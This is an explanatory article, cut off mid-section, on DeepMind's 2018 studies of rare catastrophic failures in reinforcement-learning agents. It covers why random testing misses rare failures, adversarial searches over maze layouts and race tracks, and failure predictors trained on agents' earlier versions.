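# DeepMind's adversarial search for rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement-learning agents

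## How learned agents are tested, and why rare failures escape

In 2018, DeepMind researchers published two studies of how trained agents fail. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for maze layouts that defeat agents which, on average, navigate about as well as people do. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, took a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that rarely failed, and trained a second network to predict which situations would make them fail. Both teams objected to the usual test, which runs an agent in randomly drawn situations and averages the results, because an agent can do very well on it and still fail in ways that nobody deploying it would accept.

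### Agents, episodes and scores

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and observes what has changed. Over many steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. An episode is one complete run from a starting situation to an end. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents some very small examples built at DeepMind. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps.

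A test situation consists of the conditions a tester can set before an episode starts, such as the shape of a race track, the layout of a maze or a humanoid's starting pose. The tester cannot control other randomness in the agent's choices or the simulator. Test situations are normally drawn from a probability distribution called the test distribution. For the racing car, Uesato and colleagues generated tracks by placing waypoints at random and discarding any track that crossed itself.

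Many groups in those years tested their agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform on which software plays dozens of Atari 2600 games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the platform's designers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, switched learning off, ran 500 more and reported the average score, where a score is the sum of an episode's rewards. The human scores listed for comparison were a beginner's averages over five episodes. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues noted that many groups scored only the best policy seen during training. They recommended averaging scores over the last episodes of training instead, and used the last 100 for their own results.

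All of these are average-case evaluations, in which the score is a mean over situations from the test distribution. Worst-case evaluation instead means finding the situation where the agent does worst and measuring how badly it does there. Uesato and colleagues studied catastrophic failures, which are yes-or-no events that the tester defines in advance as unacceptable. For the car, this was any collision with a wall. For the humanoid, it was a fall, counted when the head dropped below 0.7 metres. They guessed that "perhaps 99%" of the reinforcement-learning literature relied on plain random sampling, called vanilla Monte Carlo in the paper and random testing here.

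This habit has continued since the Atari games. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that evaluations of today's language-model agents still centre on the mean success rate. They point out that this rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails on any task at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file.

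### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each randomly drawn episode. The chance that it gets through n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−np) for small p. For a tester to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that chance must be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is just under 0.05, this takes about 3/p episodes. Conversely, n episodes without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/n.

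Here is what that means for an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes:

| Random tests | Chance that every one passes | Failure rate a clean run rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.5% | above about 1 in 170 |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | above about 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | above about 1 in 33,000 |
| 200,000 | 13.5% | above about 1 in 67,000 |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | above about 1 in 100,000 |

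The 500 evaluation episodes used in the Atari tests would almost certainly miss such a failure. Even if testers ran as many episodes as the average number between failures, they would still miss it more than a third of the time.

The median humanoid agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training for slightly under 300,000. Random testing for 300,000 episodes, longer than the whole training run, would still have had about a 6.5% chance of producing no falls. Most testers run far fewer episodes for evaluation than for training, and would have concluded that the agent does not fall.

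Uesato and colleagues apply the point to driving with a hypothetical company that decides one crash caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles, a probability below 10⁻⁸ per mile. They conclude that the company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles. Under the 3/p rule, it would need to drive 300 million miles without a crash.

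*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used real death rates to calculate how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. American drivers in 2013 were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, the fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If deaths do occur and the tester wants to know their rate to within 20%, the tester would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer fleet would take even longer to test, because the same number of deaths would take more miles to occur.

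Distances on the smaller of these scales can now be covered. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But that took a working robotaxi fleet, and the test was meant to measure the risk before putting such a fleet on the road. Aviation would require even more testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by random testing would mean flying a thousand aircraft continuously for about 340 years without a catastrophic error.

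A clean test record also applies only to the policy that was tested, so, strictly, the count of failure-free trials starts again when the agent is retrained. Uesato and colleagues found that their humanoid's failure rate did not fall steadily during training. Some later versions were less reliable than earlier ones, so taking the last version was a poor way to get a safe agent.

### Why the average score looks fine

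Averages over a few hundred episodes served researchers well for a long time because a single episode could not change the score much. Suppose two agents both earn 1 point in a normal episode, but one never crashes and the other crashes once in 100,000 episodes. If a crash scores 0, their true averages are 1 and 0.99999. Under this scoring, the difference is too small to matter or to show up in an ordinary test. If a crash instead scores −1 million, the second agent's true average drops to about −9. The difference is now large, but a test can still miss it. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 test episodes will include no crash, in which case both agents will average 1.

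Uesato and colleagues make this exact in an appendix, with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far the average of a random sample can stray from the truth. Let J be the agent's true expected loss, Ĵ the average loss over n random episodes, and suppose that the loss in any one episode lies between 0 and a. Then

P[J ≥ Ĵ + ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²/a²).

To keep the chance of underestimating the loss by ε or more below δ, it is enough to have

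n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With losses scaled to run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% risk of error, this gives about 600 episodes, so the old budget of 500 was reasonable for what it was meant to measure. But the number of episodes needed grows with a². If the loss from a crash equals the value of 100 million ordinary trips, a goes from 1 to 10⁸, and the same guarantee takes 10¹⁶ times as many episodes. Losses like these, where a very rare event can outweigh everything else, are called heavy-tailed.

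The 10¹⁶ should not be taken too literally. Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing about the losses except their range, and so has to allow for the most erratic agent possible. If the tester already knows that crashes are about as rare as one in a, a sharper inequality lets n grow in proportion to a instead of a². That still leaves hundreds of millions of trips at the least, in line with the 3/p rule. As Uesato and colleagues say, the exact bound depends on the estimator and the inequality, but any method that relies only on uninformed random sampling runs into the same difficulty. (The appendix also puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p tests at over 50%. Its own formula gives e^(−2), the 13.5% in the table above.)

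### Averaging over the wrong situations

Running enough random tests would solve the problems described so far, because rare failures would eventually appear in proportion to their true frequency. But no number of tests helps if the test distribution leaves out the situations that matter, because the average is then accurate only for the situations it includes.

On the original Atari platform, every game began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues wrote a program, the Brute, that exploited this by searching for a good sequence of moves and remembering it. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the best-known learning agent of the time. The Brute's average was correct, but only for a game that never varied. When the researchers changed the platform so that at each step it had a 25% chance of repeating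 the player's previous move, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

The lava world of Leike and colleagues shows the same weakness in a small grid. An agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the tester then moves the bridge by one cell. Episodes with the bridge in its old place, however many the agent completes, cannot show whether it has learned to look for the bridge or only to follow a fixed path. Ruderman and colleagues studied whole families of environments. They asked whether the distribution that researchers train and test on has biases that produce agents that fail in particular cases despite high average performance, and they found that it did in their mazes.

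An average can hide failures in a situation that is in the distribution but carries little weight. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes over its 271 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as Loupia reports. Yet in November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The crash record and the incidents can be consistent, because an average over all miles weights construction zones only by their share of those miles, so a car can perform very well overall and still perform badly there.

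### From fooled classifiers to failing agents

The agent studies took the idea of searching for failures, instead of waiting for them, largely from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by calculation, so that a network gets it wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier identifies with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to any pixel, too small for a person to notice, the classifier labels the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Measuring average accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal this kind of failure.

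Kohli and colleagues recall that many image models looked robust until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to essentially zero. Failing to find a failure may only mean that the search was weak, and random testing is one of the weakest ways to search.

Kohli, Dvijotham and Uesato belonged to DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, which worked with Ruderman and others across the company on the agent studies. Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents had mostly followed the work on images and tampered with what the agent sees. The 2018 studies left the agent's observations alone and instead changed the maze, the track or the starting pose. Uesato and colleagues used only situations that the normal test distribution could have produced, so every failure they found was one the agent might have met in ordinary use. Even without a malicious attacker, a track that makes the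 car crash would come up sooner or later.

Working in a simulator also avoids a problem in image research, where a person has to decide the right answer once an altered picture is no longer nearly identical to the original. A simulator can detect automatically whether the humanoid has fallen. The two studies chose which situations to test in different ways. One searched directly for maze layouts that lowered the agent's score, while the other used the agent's mistakes during training to learn a failure predictor.

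## The 2018 maze study: searching for layouts on which good navigators fail

Ruderman and colleagues tested agents on finding a goal in a three-dimensional maze, a task that reinforcement learning seemed to have mastered. The agent sees only what is in front of it, as in a first-person video game. A program called a procedural generator builds each maze from random choices, so the agent rarely meets the same layout twice. By 2018, trained agents were doing about as well as people on these mazes, on average.

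Walls hide most of a maze at any moment, so a navigator needs memory as well as sight. To help with this, researchers had trained some earlier maze agents to do two things as well as navigate. The agents had to estimate the distance to visible surfaces and predict whether they had recently passed through the same spot.

Earlier work had already given reasons to doubt high maze scores. Agents can memorise a large collection of training mazes, even random ones, and two agents with the same perfect training score can perform very differently on new mazes. Adding randomness to the environment does not reliably prevent or even reveal memorisation. In experiments that varied the start, the goal and the layout separately, an agent tested on its training maps learned to use what it had seen of them, but it could not do the same on new maps.

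This is overfitting, and the standard check for it is to test the agent on mazes it did not train on. An agent that has only memorised its training mazes will do badly. Ruderman and colleagues were looking for a weakness this check can miss. Their agents did well on average over generated mazes, where remembering old layouts is little help, but the team wanted to know whether there were still kinds of maze the agents had never learned to handle.

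### Searching over walls

Write m for a maze layout and R(m) for the agent's expected reward in it, meaning the average total reward it would earn over many episodes in that one maze. Random testing estimates the mean of R(m) over the test distribution D,

E[R(m)], with m drawn from D.

Worst-case search looks for the minimum instead:

min R(m), over all layouts m.

R(m) is an average over only what varies between episodes in the same maze, including the agent's own random choices. If the agent gets lost once through bad luck, R(m) barely changes. A maze scores very badly only if the agent gets lost there most of the time.

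Someone attacking an image classifier can use its equations to calculate how each pixel affects the answer, then slightly adjust all the pixels at once. This is much harder with maze walls, because a wall is either there or not, and its effect on the reward passes through the simulator and a long series of the agent's decisions. Kohli and colleagues describe the maze search as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the expected reward. This type of method uses only the agent's score in each maze tested, so it doesn't require equations for the agent or the simulator.

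Evolutionary search is a common example. On mazes, it would go like this:

1. Draw a batch of layouts from the generator.
2. Run the agent for several episodes in each layout and average the rewards, to get an estimate of R(m).
3. Keep the layouts with the lowest estimates and drop the rest.
4. Make slightly altered copies of the survivors, for instance by adding, removing or moving a wall. Throw out any copy in which the walls cut off the goal.
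5. Score the new batch, and repeat until the estimates stop falling or the budget runs out.

The total number of episodes is the number of layouts per batch, times the episodes per layout, times the number of rounds. With 20 layouts, 10 episodes each and 30 rounds, that is 6,000 episodes.

Running too few episodes per layout can make an ordinary maze look especially hard. Suppose an agent finds the goal 90% of the time in every maze. If the tester tries 1,000 layouts for three episodes each, the agent will on average fail all three in one of them (1,000 × 0.1³ = 1), and the search will pick out that layout as a disaster. Ten new episodes in the same maze would almost certainly include a success, because the chance of ten more failures in a row is one in 10 billion. The tester therefore has to run the worst layout again at the end, and use only the new episodes to report how often the agent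 fails there.

The search also needs mazes in which the agent does only slightly worse than usual. If the agent earned full reward everywhere except in a few isolated layouts, the scores in step 3 would all look alike and couldn't guide the search. The search works best when small changes to the walls make the agent gradually worse, because each round can then start from a slightly harder maze than the last. Reward is useful for this when it drops before the agent fails outright, for example because a slower trip earns less.

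### Lost in simple mazes

The search found mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal at all, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. Kohli and colleagues chart the number of mazes at each failure probability. Most mazes have a low failure probability, but in a small fraction it is close to 1, so the agent fails almost every time. Random sampling almost never finds these mazes.

This pattern is worse for some users than the average suggests. If an agent fails at random in 0.1% of episodes, its user can try again. But a household robot that could not handle the layout of one home in a thousand would never work in that home, even though its average failure rate would also be 0.1%.

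A search that rewards low scores tends to find mazes that are just difficult, and a tester would learn little about the agent from a low score in a very difficult maze. But Kohli and colleagues report that the failure probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing a wall cannot block a route or lengthen the shortest path to the goal, so the agents were failing in mazes that had become easier by any ordinary standard.

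The failures also did not depend on one exact arrangement of walls, whereas an adversarial image usually works because of a precise pattern of tiny changes. If the agent still fails in a maze after many of the walls are removed, that maze belongs to a larger group of layouts that cause failures.

An agent can have a high average score across complicated mazes and still fail in an easy one. Consider a hand-written program that always follows the wall on its left. In a maze of narrow corridors whose walls all connect, it will always reach the goal, however many twists there are. But if the goal is in the middle of a large empty room, the program will circle the room forever, and removing more walls will not help. If the maze generator hardly ever makes such rooms, the program's average score will still be close to perfect. DeepMind's agents had probably learned something much messier than this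 rule, but they could fail in easy mazes for a similar reason.

The comparison with people used averages, but two navigators with the same average can find quite different mazes hard. In a maze with most of its walls gone, a person could often see the goal from across the room.

### Why the same mazes defeat different agents

Ruderman and colleagues also tried the mazes on other agents. These agents tended to fail on the same mazes as the original agent, even when their neural network architectures were significantly different.

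Separately trained networks normally start from different random settings and see different mazes, so if a failure came from an accident in one agent's training, there would be no particular reason for another agent to share it. A quirk of one network design would not explain why failures transferred to a very different design, and the mazes were too simple for difficulty to be a good explanation. The agents still shared the task, the reward and the kind of mazes they trained on.

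The training mazes are the most obvious possible cause of these failures. Suppose one kind of maze appears once in a million episodes. An agent that trains for 10 million episodes will see it about ten times, which is very little practice for any network design. Always failing in such mazes would also lower the agent's average score by at most one part in a million, so training puts almost no pressure on the agent to improve there. Testers who use the same maze generator will almost never see the problem either.

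Some of the transfer between maze agents may also have a broader cause, the way deep networks learn to act from images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) used Atari games to study the directions in which shifting an agent's input most disturbs its choices. These directions correlated strongly across different moments of play, and agents trained to resist such disturbances shared them with ordinary agents. According to the title, agents also share them across Markov decision processes (MDPs), the formal name for the problems that reinforcement-learning agents solve. Agents that learned different games had no training levels in common, so common levels cannot explain a weakness they share. However, these disturbances differ from a bad maze because they change what the agent sees and leave the game itself alone.

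Training the same kind of agent with a different generator, one that makes plenty of open, simple mazes, could separate the two explanations. If the failures went away, that would mean the old generator had caused them.

Whatever the cause, transfer makes backup agents less useful. If three agents each fail in one maze in 1,000, all three will fail together in one maze in a billion if their failures are independent, but in one in 1,000 if they fail in the same mazes. Real systems will be somewhere in between. Combining several models did help in experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where agents had to avoid catastrophes in small grid worlds they had not trained on (summarised in Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*).

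Transfer also reduces the number of episodes needed for testing. Finding a bad maze may take thousands of episodes, but trying it on another agent takes only a few. Mazes that defeated an old version of an agent are a good place to start looking for faults in a retrained one, while random tests of the old version are of little use for this.

### Are these mazes too rare to matter?

Random sampling almost never produces these mazes. If they come up once in a million episodes, fixing every failure on them would hardly change the agent's average performance. An operator can reasonably ignore them if the agent will only ever face mazes from this generator and getting lost wastes a trip but does no other harm.

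Uesato and colleagues argue that rare failures matter in driving because one crash can outweigh millions of good miles. This argument applies less well to mazes, because getting lost in a simulated maze is much less serious than a crash. Ruderman and colleagues call getting lost a catastrophic failure because the agent fails completely, and they argue that it matters because the distribution itself may be biased.

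The claim is easiest to see if the failure rate is split into its parts. Let p(m) be the probability that maze m comes up, and f(m) the probability that the agent fails in it. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ p(m) f(m), summed over all mazes.

The agent determines f, but p depends on whoever wrote the generator, who may have chosen the number of walls to make interesting mazes without considering how often real buildings have large open rooms. If a bad kind of maze makes up one in a million of the generator's layouts but one in 100 of the places where people use the agent, those mazes will cause 10,000 times as many failures in use as in testing, even though the agent is the same.

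The significance of a failure depends on the total probability of all the layouts on which the agent fails, not on the probability of the one maze that the search found. A grid with 100 places where a wall may or may not stand has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 10³⁰. If the generator spreads its choices widely, every single layout is extremely improbable, including those that the agent solves easily. The wall-removal result suggests that the agent fails on many layouts, but a search for the worst case does not measure their total probability.

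The bias argument could be made about almost any agent, since every generator favours some layouts over others and somebody could invent a distribution of mazes on which the agent does terribly. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the agent should have handled the neglected mazes, and here the reason is that they are simple. Anyone who had watched the agent get through a complicated maze would expect it to manage one with far fewer walls. The argument would be much weaker if the search had found only extremely difficult mazes.

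Because the failures are rare, they have little effect on the agent's average performance on mazes from the generator. But their rarity there doesn't show that the agent is reliable elsewhere, and Ruderman and colleagues were mainly interested in whether there were ways in which it had failed to generalise.

Ruderman and colleagues presented the work in May 2019 at a workshop on safe machine learning, where 14 of the 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples. Krakovna, who helped organise the workshop, reports that Ian Goodfellow urged researchers to look beyond small changes to an existing input, and that a panel recommended more work on realistic threats. The maze failures fit that advice fairly well because they can happen without anyone tampering with the agent's camera, but how realistic they are depends on whether such layouts occur where people use the agent.

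### Everett's search over race tracks and harvest fields

Richard Everett, second author on the maze study, developed a related method at the University of Oxford at about the same time. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) searched for the layouts on which agents do best as well as worst, then trained new agents on selected layouts. They call a layout a world, and the system that proposes layouts a World Agent.

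Their search does not move walls one at a time. The team first used a hand-written generator to make a large set of example worlds, and trained a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of neural networks. One compresses each world into a short list of numbers, z, and the other, G, turns such a list back into a world. An extra processing step makes sure that the result is valid. The search then looks for the list

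z* = argmax M(G(z), T(z)),

where T(z) is the record of what the agents did in that world and M is whatever the tester wants to maximise. To find the worst world, M is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Searching over a short list of numbers is easier than searching over every square of a map. Because G learned from the generator's worlds, it also tends to produce worlds that resemble them. That keeps the results realistic by the generator's standards, but it means that the search may inherit the generator's blind spots.

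The team tried two search methods, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that keeps the best candidates from each batch, mutates them, and adjusts how widely it searches. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. A longer draft of *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes the choice as a trade-off. When episodes are slow or expensive to run, it makes sense to use as few as possible. Otherwise, a tester can use a method that takes longer but finds worlds where the agent does worse.

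In one test, a racing game, the agent had to get round a track quickly, and an episode ended early if the agent left the road. The worst track the search found had many sharp, unexpected corners. The agent crashed on it consistently and scored 0.13. On the best track, which was close to a plain rectangle, it scored 0.99.

In the other test, four agents competed to harvest resources that grow back faster when more resources are nearby. Their average reward was 0.61. The search lowered it to 0.05 by spreading the resources out and raised it to 0.92 by grouping them and removing walls.

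These results show that agents with a good average can do much worse in particular worlds, but they are weaker evidence of bad agents than the failures in simple mazes. A track full of sharp corners would slow down any driver. Resources that are far apart grow back slowly, so even perfect harvesters would collect less. A fairer measure is regret, the gap between the reward the agent got and what the best possible agent would have got in the same world. An agent that gets lost in a nearly empty maze has high regret, since a competent navigator would have reached the goal. Later researchers have often searched for high regret instead of low reward, though they usually have to use a lower bound on regret because nobody knows what the best possible agent would do.

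The team also used the search to choose training worlds. In the harvesting game, one agent had a beam that temporarily removes rivals, and it used the beam often. The team then trained new agents only on worlds in which nobody had hit anyone with the beam for a whole episode, many of which had walls separating the armed agent from the others. Conflict, measured by how much time agents spent knocked out, fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Equality of rewards, on a scale where 1 means that everyone earns the same, rose from 0.33 to 0.78, although the group earned less in total. Everett and colleagues attribute the change to the armed agent never learning to connect the beam with a higher reward. If they are right, the agent might well start using the beam often if it continued training in worlds without those walls.

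For the racing game, the team did the reverse and trained new agents only on tracks where a crash was more likely than not. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04. A similar experiment with mazes would help to explain the failures there, by showing whether they become less common when the training distribution changes. The new racing agents also drove more slowly, which reduced their reward by 5%, so they may have learned general caution more than any particular skill at corners.

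These failures were common, however. An agent that crashes in 11% of episodes has a 97% chance of crashing at least once in 30 random tests, and even the retrained agents crashed about once in 25 episodes. Crashes this frequent give a search plenty of feedback about which tracks are dangerous, but it would get almost none from an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes.

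## Learning where an agent will fail from its weaker earlier versions

Even an agent that now fails once in 100,000 episodes failed often while it was learning. Uesato and colleagues used those early failures to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in a given situation. They then ran the agent only in situations that the network rated as dangerous. The task, which they call failure search, is to find a single failure in as few episodes as possible.

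### What a tester would do with perfect knowledge

Let x be the test situation, which the tester chooses, and let Z be the remaining randomness in the agent and the simulator, which the tester can neither control nor observe. The outcome, c(x, Z), is 1 if the agent fails catastrophically and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure in situation x is then

f*(x) = P[c(x, Z) = 1].

The agent's overall failure probability, p, is the average of f*(x) over the test distribution, and random testing needs 1/p episodes on average to find a failure.

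If a tester knew f*, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly in the situation with the highest f*(x) until it failed. No other situation gives a higher chance of failure in any one episode, and the tester learns nothing from a pass because f* is already known. Repeating the same situation can produce a different outcome because Z differs from one episode to the next. If the agent crashes half the time on its worst track, this search takes two episodes on average, even if the agent crashes on only one random track in 100,000.

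Nobody knows f*, so the tester uses a learned approximation, f. This saves time only if the tester can draw new situations quickly and compute f(x) in far less time than an episode takes to run. Both are usually true in a simulator, where a small network can rate many tracks in the time the car takes to drive round one.

### Why a yes-or-no outcome is so little help

The obvious way to learn f is to run the finished agent in many situations and train a network on the outcomes. Uesato and colleagues compare this to one step of the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. Like the evolutionary search on mazes, the cross-entropy method keeps the worst situations in each batch (say the worst tenth) and then tries similar ones.

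If the agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no failures. Every situation in such a batch scores 0, so there is no worst tenth to keep. Collecting ten failures to learn from would take about a million episodes, and a tester who wanted only one would usually have found it long before that.

A graded score, such as how close the car came to the wall, would guide the search, as reward did in the mazes. But someone has to choose the score, and a bad choice misdirects the search. Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that would work with only a record of failures and passes.

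### Using the agent's own past

They call their solution a continuation approach. Continuation methods in mathematics solve an easy version of a problem first and use its solution to get started on a harder one. Here the easy problem is to predict the failures of weaker agents that are related to the one under test, and the training run has already produced plenty of those. The procedure is:

1. In every training episode, record the situation, the training step, the amount of exploration noise and whether the agent failed.
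2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails so often that the situation hardly matters.
3. Train a network on the remaining episodes to predict the probability of failure from the situation, the step and the noise.
4. Set the step and the noise to the values for the agent under test, and use the network's output as f(x).

Exploration noise is a random disturbance that the training program adds to the agent's actions to make it try new things. The agent fails more often with this noise than without it, which provides more failures to learn from. The log requires no extra episodes, because it records ones the agent had to play for training anyway.

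Suppose an early version of an agent fails once in 100 episodes and the final version once in 100,000. Over 200,000 episodes, the early version would fail about 2,000 times and the final version about twice. Two failures are too few for a network to learn what a dangerous track looks like, but 2,000 might be enough.

A real log falls somewhere in between. If the failure rate dropped from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 over those 200,000 episodes, by the same percentage each episode, the log would contain about 290 failures. Half of them would come from the first tenth of the log, when the agent least resembled the one under test. Discarding more of the early episodes makes the remaining failures more relevant but leaves fewer of them.

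Uesato and colleagues use a simple case to show why failures of much weaker agents can still be useful. Write θ for the training step and noise, and suppose that

f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ),

where g depends only on the situation and h only on the agent. Over the course of training h may fall a thousandfold, but g stays the same. If a hairpin bend is 50 times as dangerous as a gentle curve for the early agent, it is still 50 times as dangerous for the final one. The search only has to know which situations are worst, so it needs the shape of g and can ignore h. A failure from any stage of training then helps to locate the failures of the final agent, however rare they have become.

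Real agents will not follow this formula exactly. One might master hairpins halfway through training but keep crashing in narrow double bends, which would then become the more dangerous of the two. A network that ignored the training step would keep selecting hairpins for testing. With θ as an input, it can learn that hairpins were more dangerous early in training and double bends later, provided the log contains enough late failures.

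### Choosing the next situation

With a perfect predictor, the tester would simply run the situation with the highest f(x). With an imperfect one, this could go badly wrong. If the network has wrongly given its top rating to a harmless track, the tester will run that track forever. Uesato and colleagues therefore add some variety:

1. Draw n situations at random from the test distribution.
2. Compute f for each of them.
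3. Run the agent once in the situation with the highest f.
4. If the agent passes, go back to step 1 and draw n new situations.

For each test, DeepMind drew n random situations and ran the agent in the one the predictor ranked most likely to cause a failure, with n = 1,000 for the racing car and n = 10,000 for the humanoid. With n = 1, this is ordinary random testing. A larger n relies more on the predictor, because the chosen situation comes from further up its ranking, while a smaller n spreads the tests over more kinds of situation and gives some protection against the predictor's mistakes.

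Even with perfect predictions, the search can raise the failure rate at most n-fold, because any particular situation is at most n times as likely to rank first in a batch as to turn up in a single random draw. For an agent that fails once in a million episodes, a search with n = 1,000 will need at least 1,000 episodes on average to find a failure.

### A car and a humanoid that rarely fail

The driving agent controls a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. At each step it receives 15 numbers that describe the car's position and speed and the nearby track, and it earns reward for speed along the centre line. Twelve numbers determine the shape of the track. The humanoid is a body with 21 degrees of freedom in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and it earns reward for keeping its head high.

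Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from recordings of another trained agent. They left out the first ten seconds of each recording, and all recordings that ended in a fall, so that the humanoid would not start from a hopeless position. This produced about 60 million poses, so the agent was unlikely to start from the same one twice.

After ordinary training, both agents failed too often to test the method well. The team therefore trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut its failure rate about twentyfold. They then halved the remaining failure rate by having the agent always take its most likely action instead of choosing at random in proportion to its probabilities. For the humanoid, they mixed 1,000 demonstrations by the earlier agent into the training data, which made failures about four times rarer. They tested five agents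 in each domain.

Reliability went up and down during training, so for each humanoid agent in the test, the team picked the most reliable version rather than the last, using risk estimates based on the failure predictor. This probably made the search harder, since a version that often failed where the predictor expected failures would have looked unreliable and would not have been picked. It also means that the log could include episodes from later versions as well as earlier ones, so the predictor did not always learn from earlier versions alone.

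For driving, the predictor was a plain network with four layers of 32 units, trained on the last 150,000 episodes. The best humanoid agents failed so rarely that the team chose a design that gets more out of a few examples. It looks up the 32 logged episodes most similar to the new one and gives each a weight, w, which is larger the closer the match. (A small network, trained for the purpose, decides what counts as similar.) The prediction is

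f = (b + total w of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + total w of all 32 neighbours),

where b is a learned constant. When the matches are close, this is roughly the weighted share of neighbours that failed. When nothing in the log resembles the new episode, all the weights are near zero and the prediction is about 1/2. This predictor used the last 200,000 episodes.

The team chose both networks' settings by accuracy on held-out training data and did not tune n. A tester with a real agent would have to do the same, since tuning on the search results would require already knowing the failures that the search is supposed to find.

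### Thirty-three episodes instead of 110,000

The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the lowest and highest of the five agents in brackets.

| | Search with the predictor | Random testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 198 (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

These numbers depend little on luck in any single search, because Uesato and colleagues ran each agent for 5 million random episodes and 20,000 chosen by the predictor. They used the share that failed to calculate how many episodes each method would need, on average, to find a failure. The median humanoid agent failed in about 45 of the random episodes and 600 of the chosen ones. Even in its worst result on the humanoid, the predictor-based search needed 56 episodes, far fewer than the 60,000 that random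 testing needed in its best.

The predictor was still wrong most of the time. In the median case, the humanoid fell in only about one in 33 of the poses that the predictor had each picked as the worst of 10,000. The search worked so well because this failure rate was far higher than one in 110,000.

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in episodes, because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, which makes it 61 times faster overall. For driving, the predictor took only 4.5 minutes to train. Kohli and colleagues later wrote that failures which would have taken days to find now took minutes, which is true of the search itself. Each predictor only has to be trained once, so the training time matters less if the tester wants many failures. At these rates, finding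 ten humanoid failures would take about a month with random testing and just over two hours with the predictor, including training.

The team also tried values of n ten times smaller and ten times larger than those they had chosen. The speed-ups below are the median effort random testing required divided by the median effort the search required.

| | Situations per episode (n) | Median episodes to a failure | Approximate speed-up |
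|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 43 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 330 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 640 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 3,300 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 10,000 |

The results do not depend on a lucky choice of n, and the largest value worked best on both agents. For the humanoid at n = 1,000, no search could have been more than 1,000 times faster than random testing. This one was about 640 times faster, so the predictor was very good at picking out the most dangerous thousandth of poses. At n = 100,000, the search achieved only about a tenth of the maximum possible speedup. Either the predictor could not tell which of those poses were the very worst, or none of them was dangerous enough to allow a larger speedup.

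### Replaying the old failures

If the training log contains many failures, a tester could skip the predictor and just run the final agent in the situations where it failed before. Uesato and colleagues tested this method, which they called prioritized replay. They started with failures from the training runs with the least noise, most recent first, and then moved on to failures from noisier runs.

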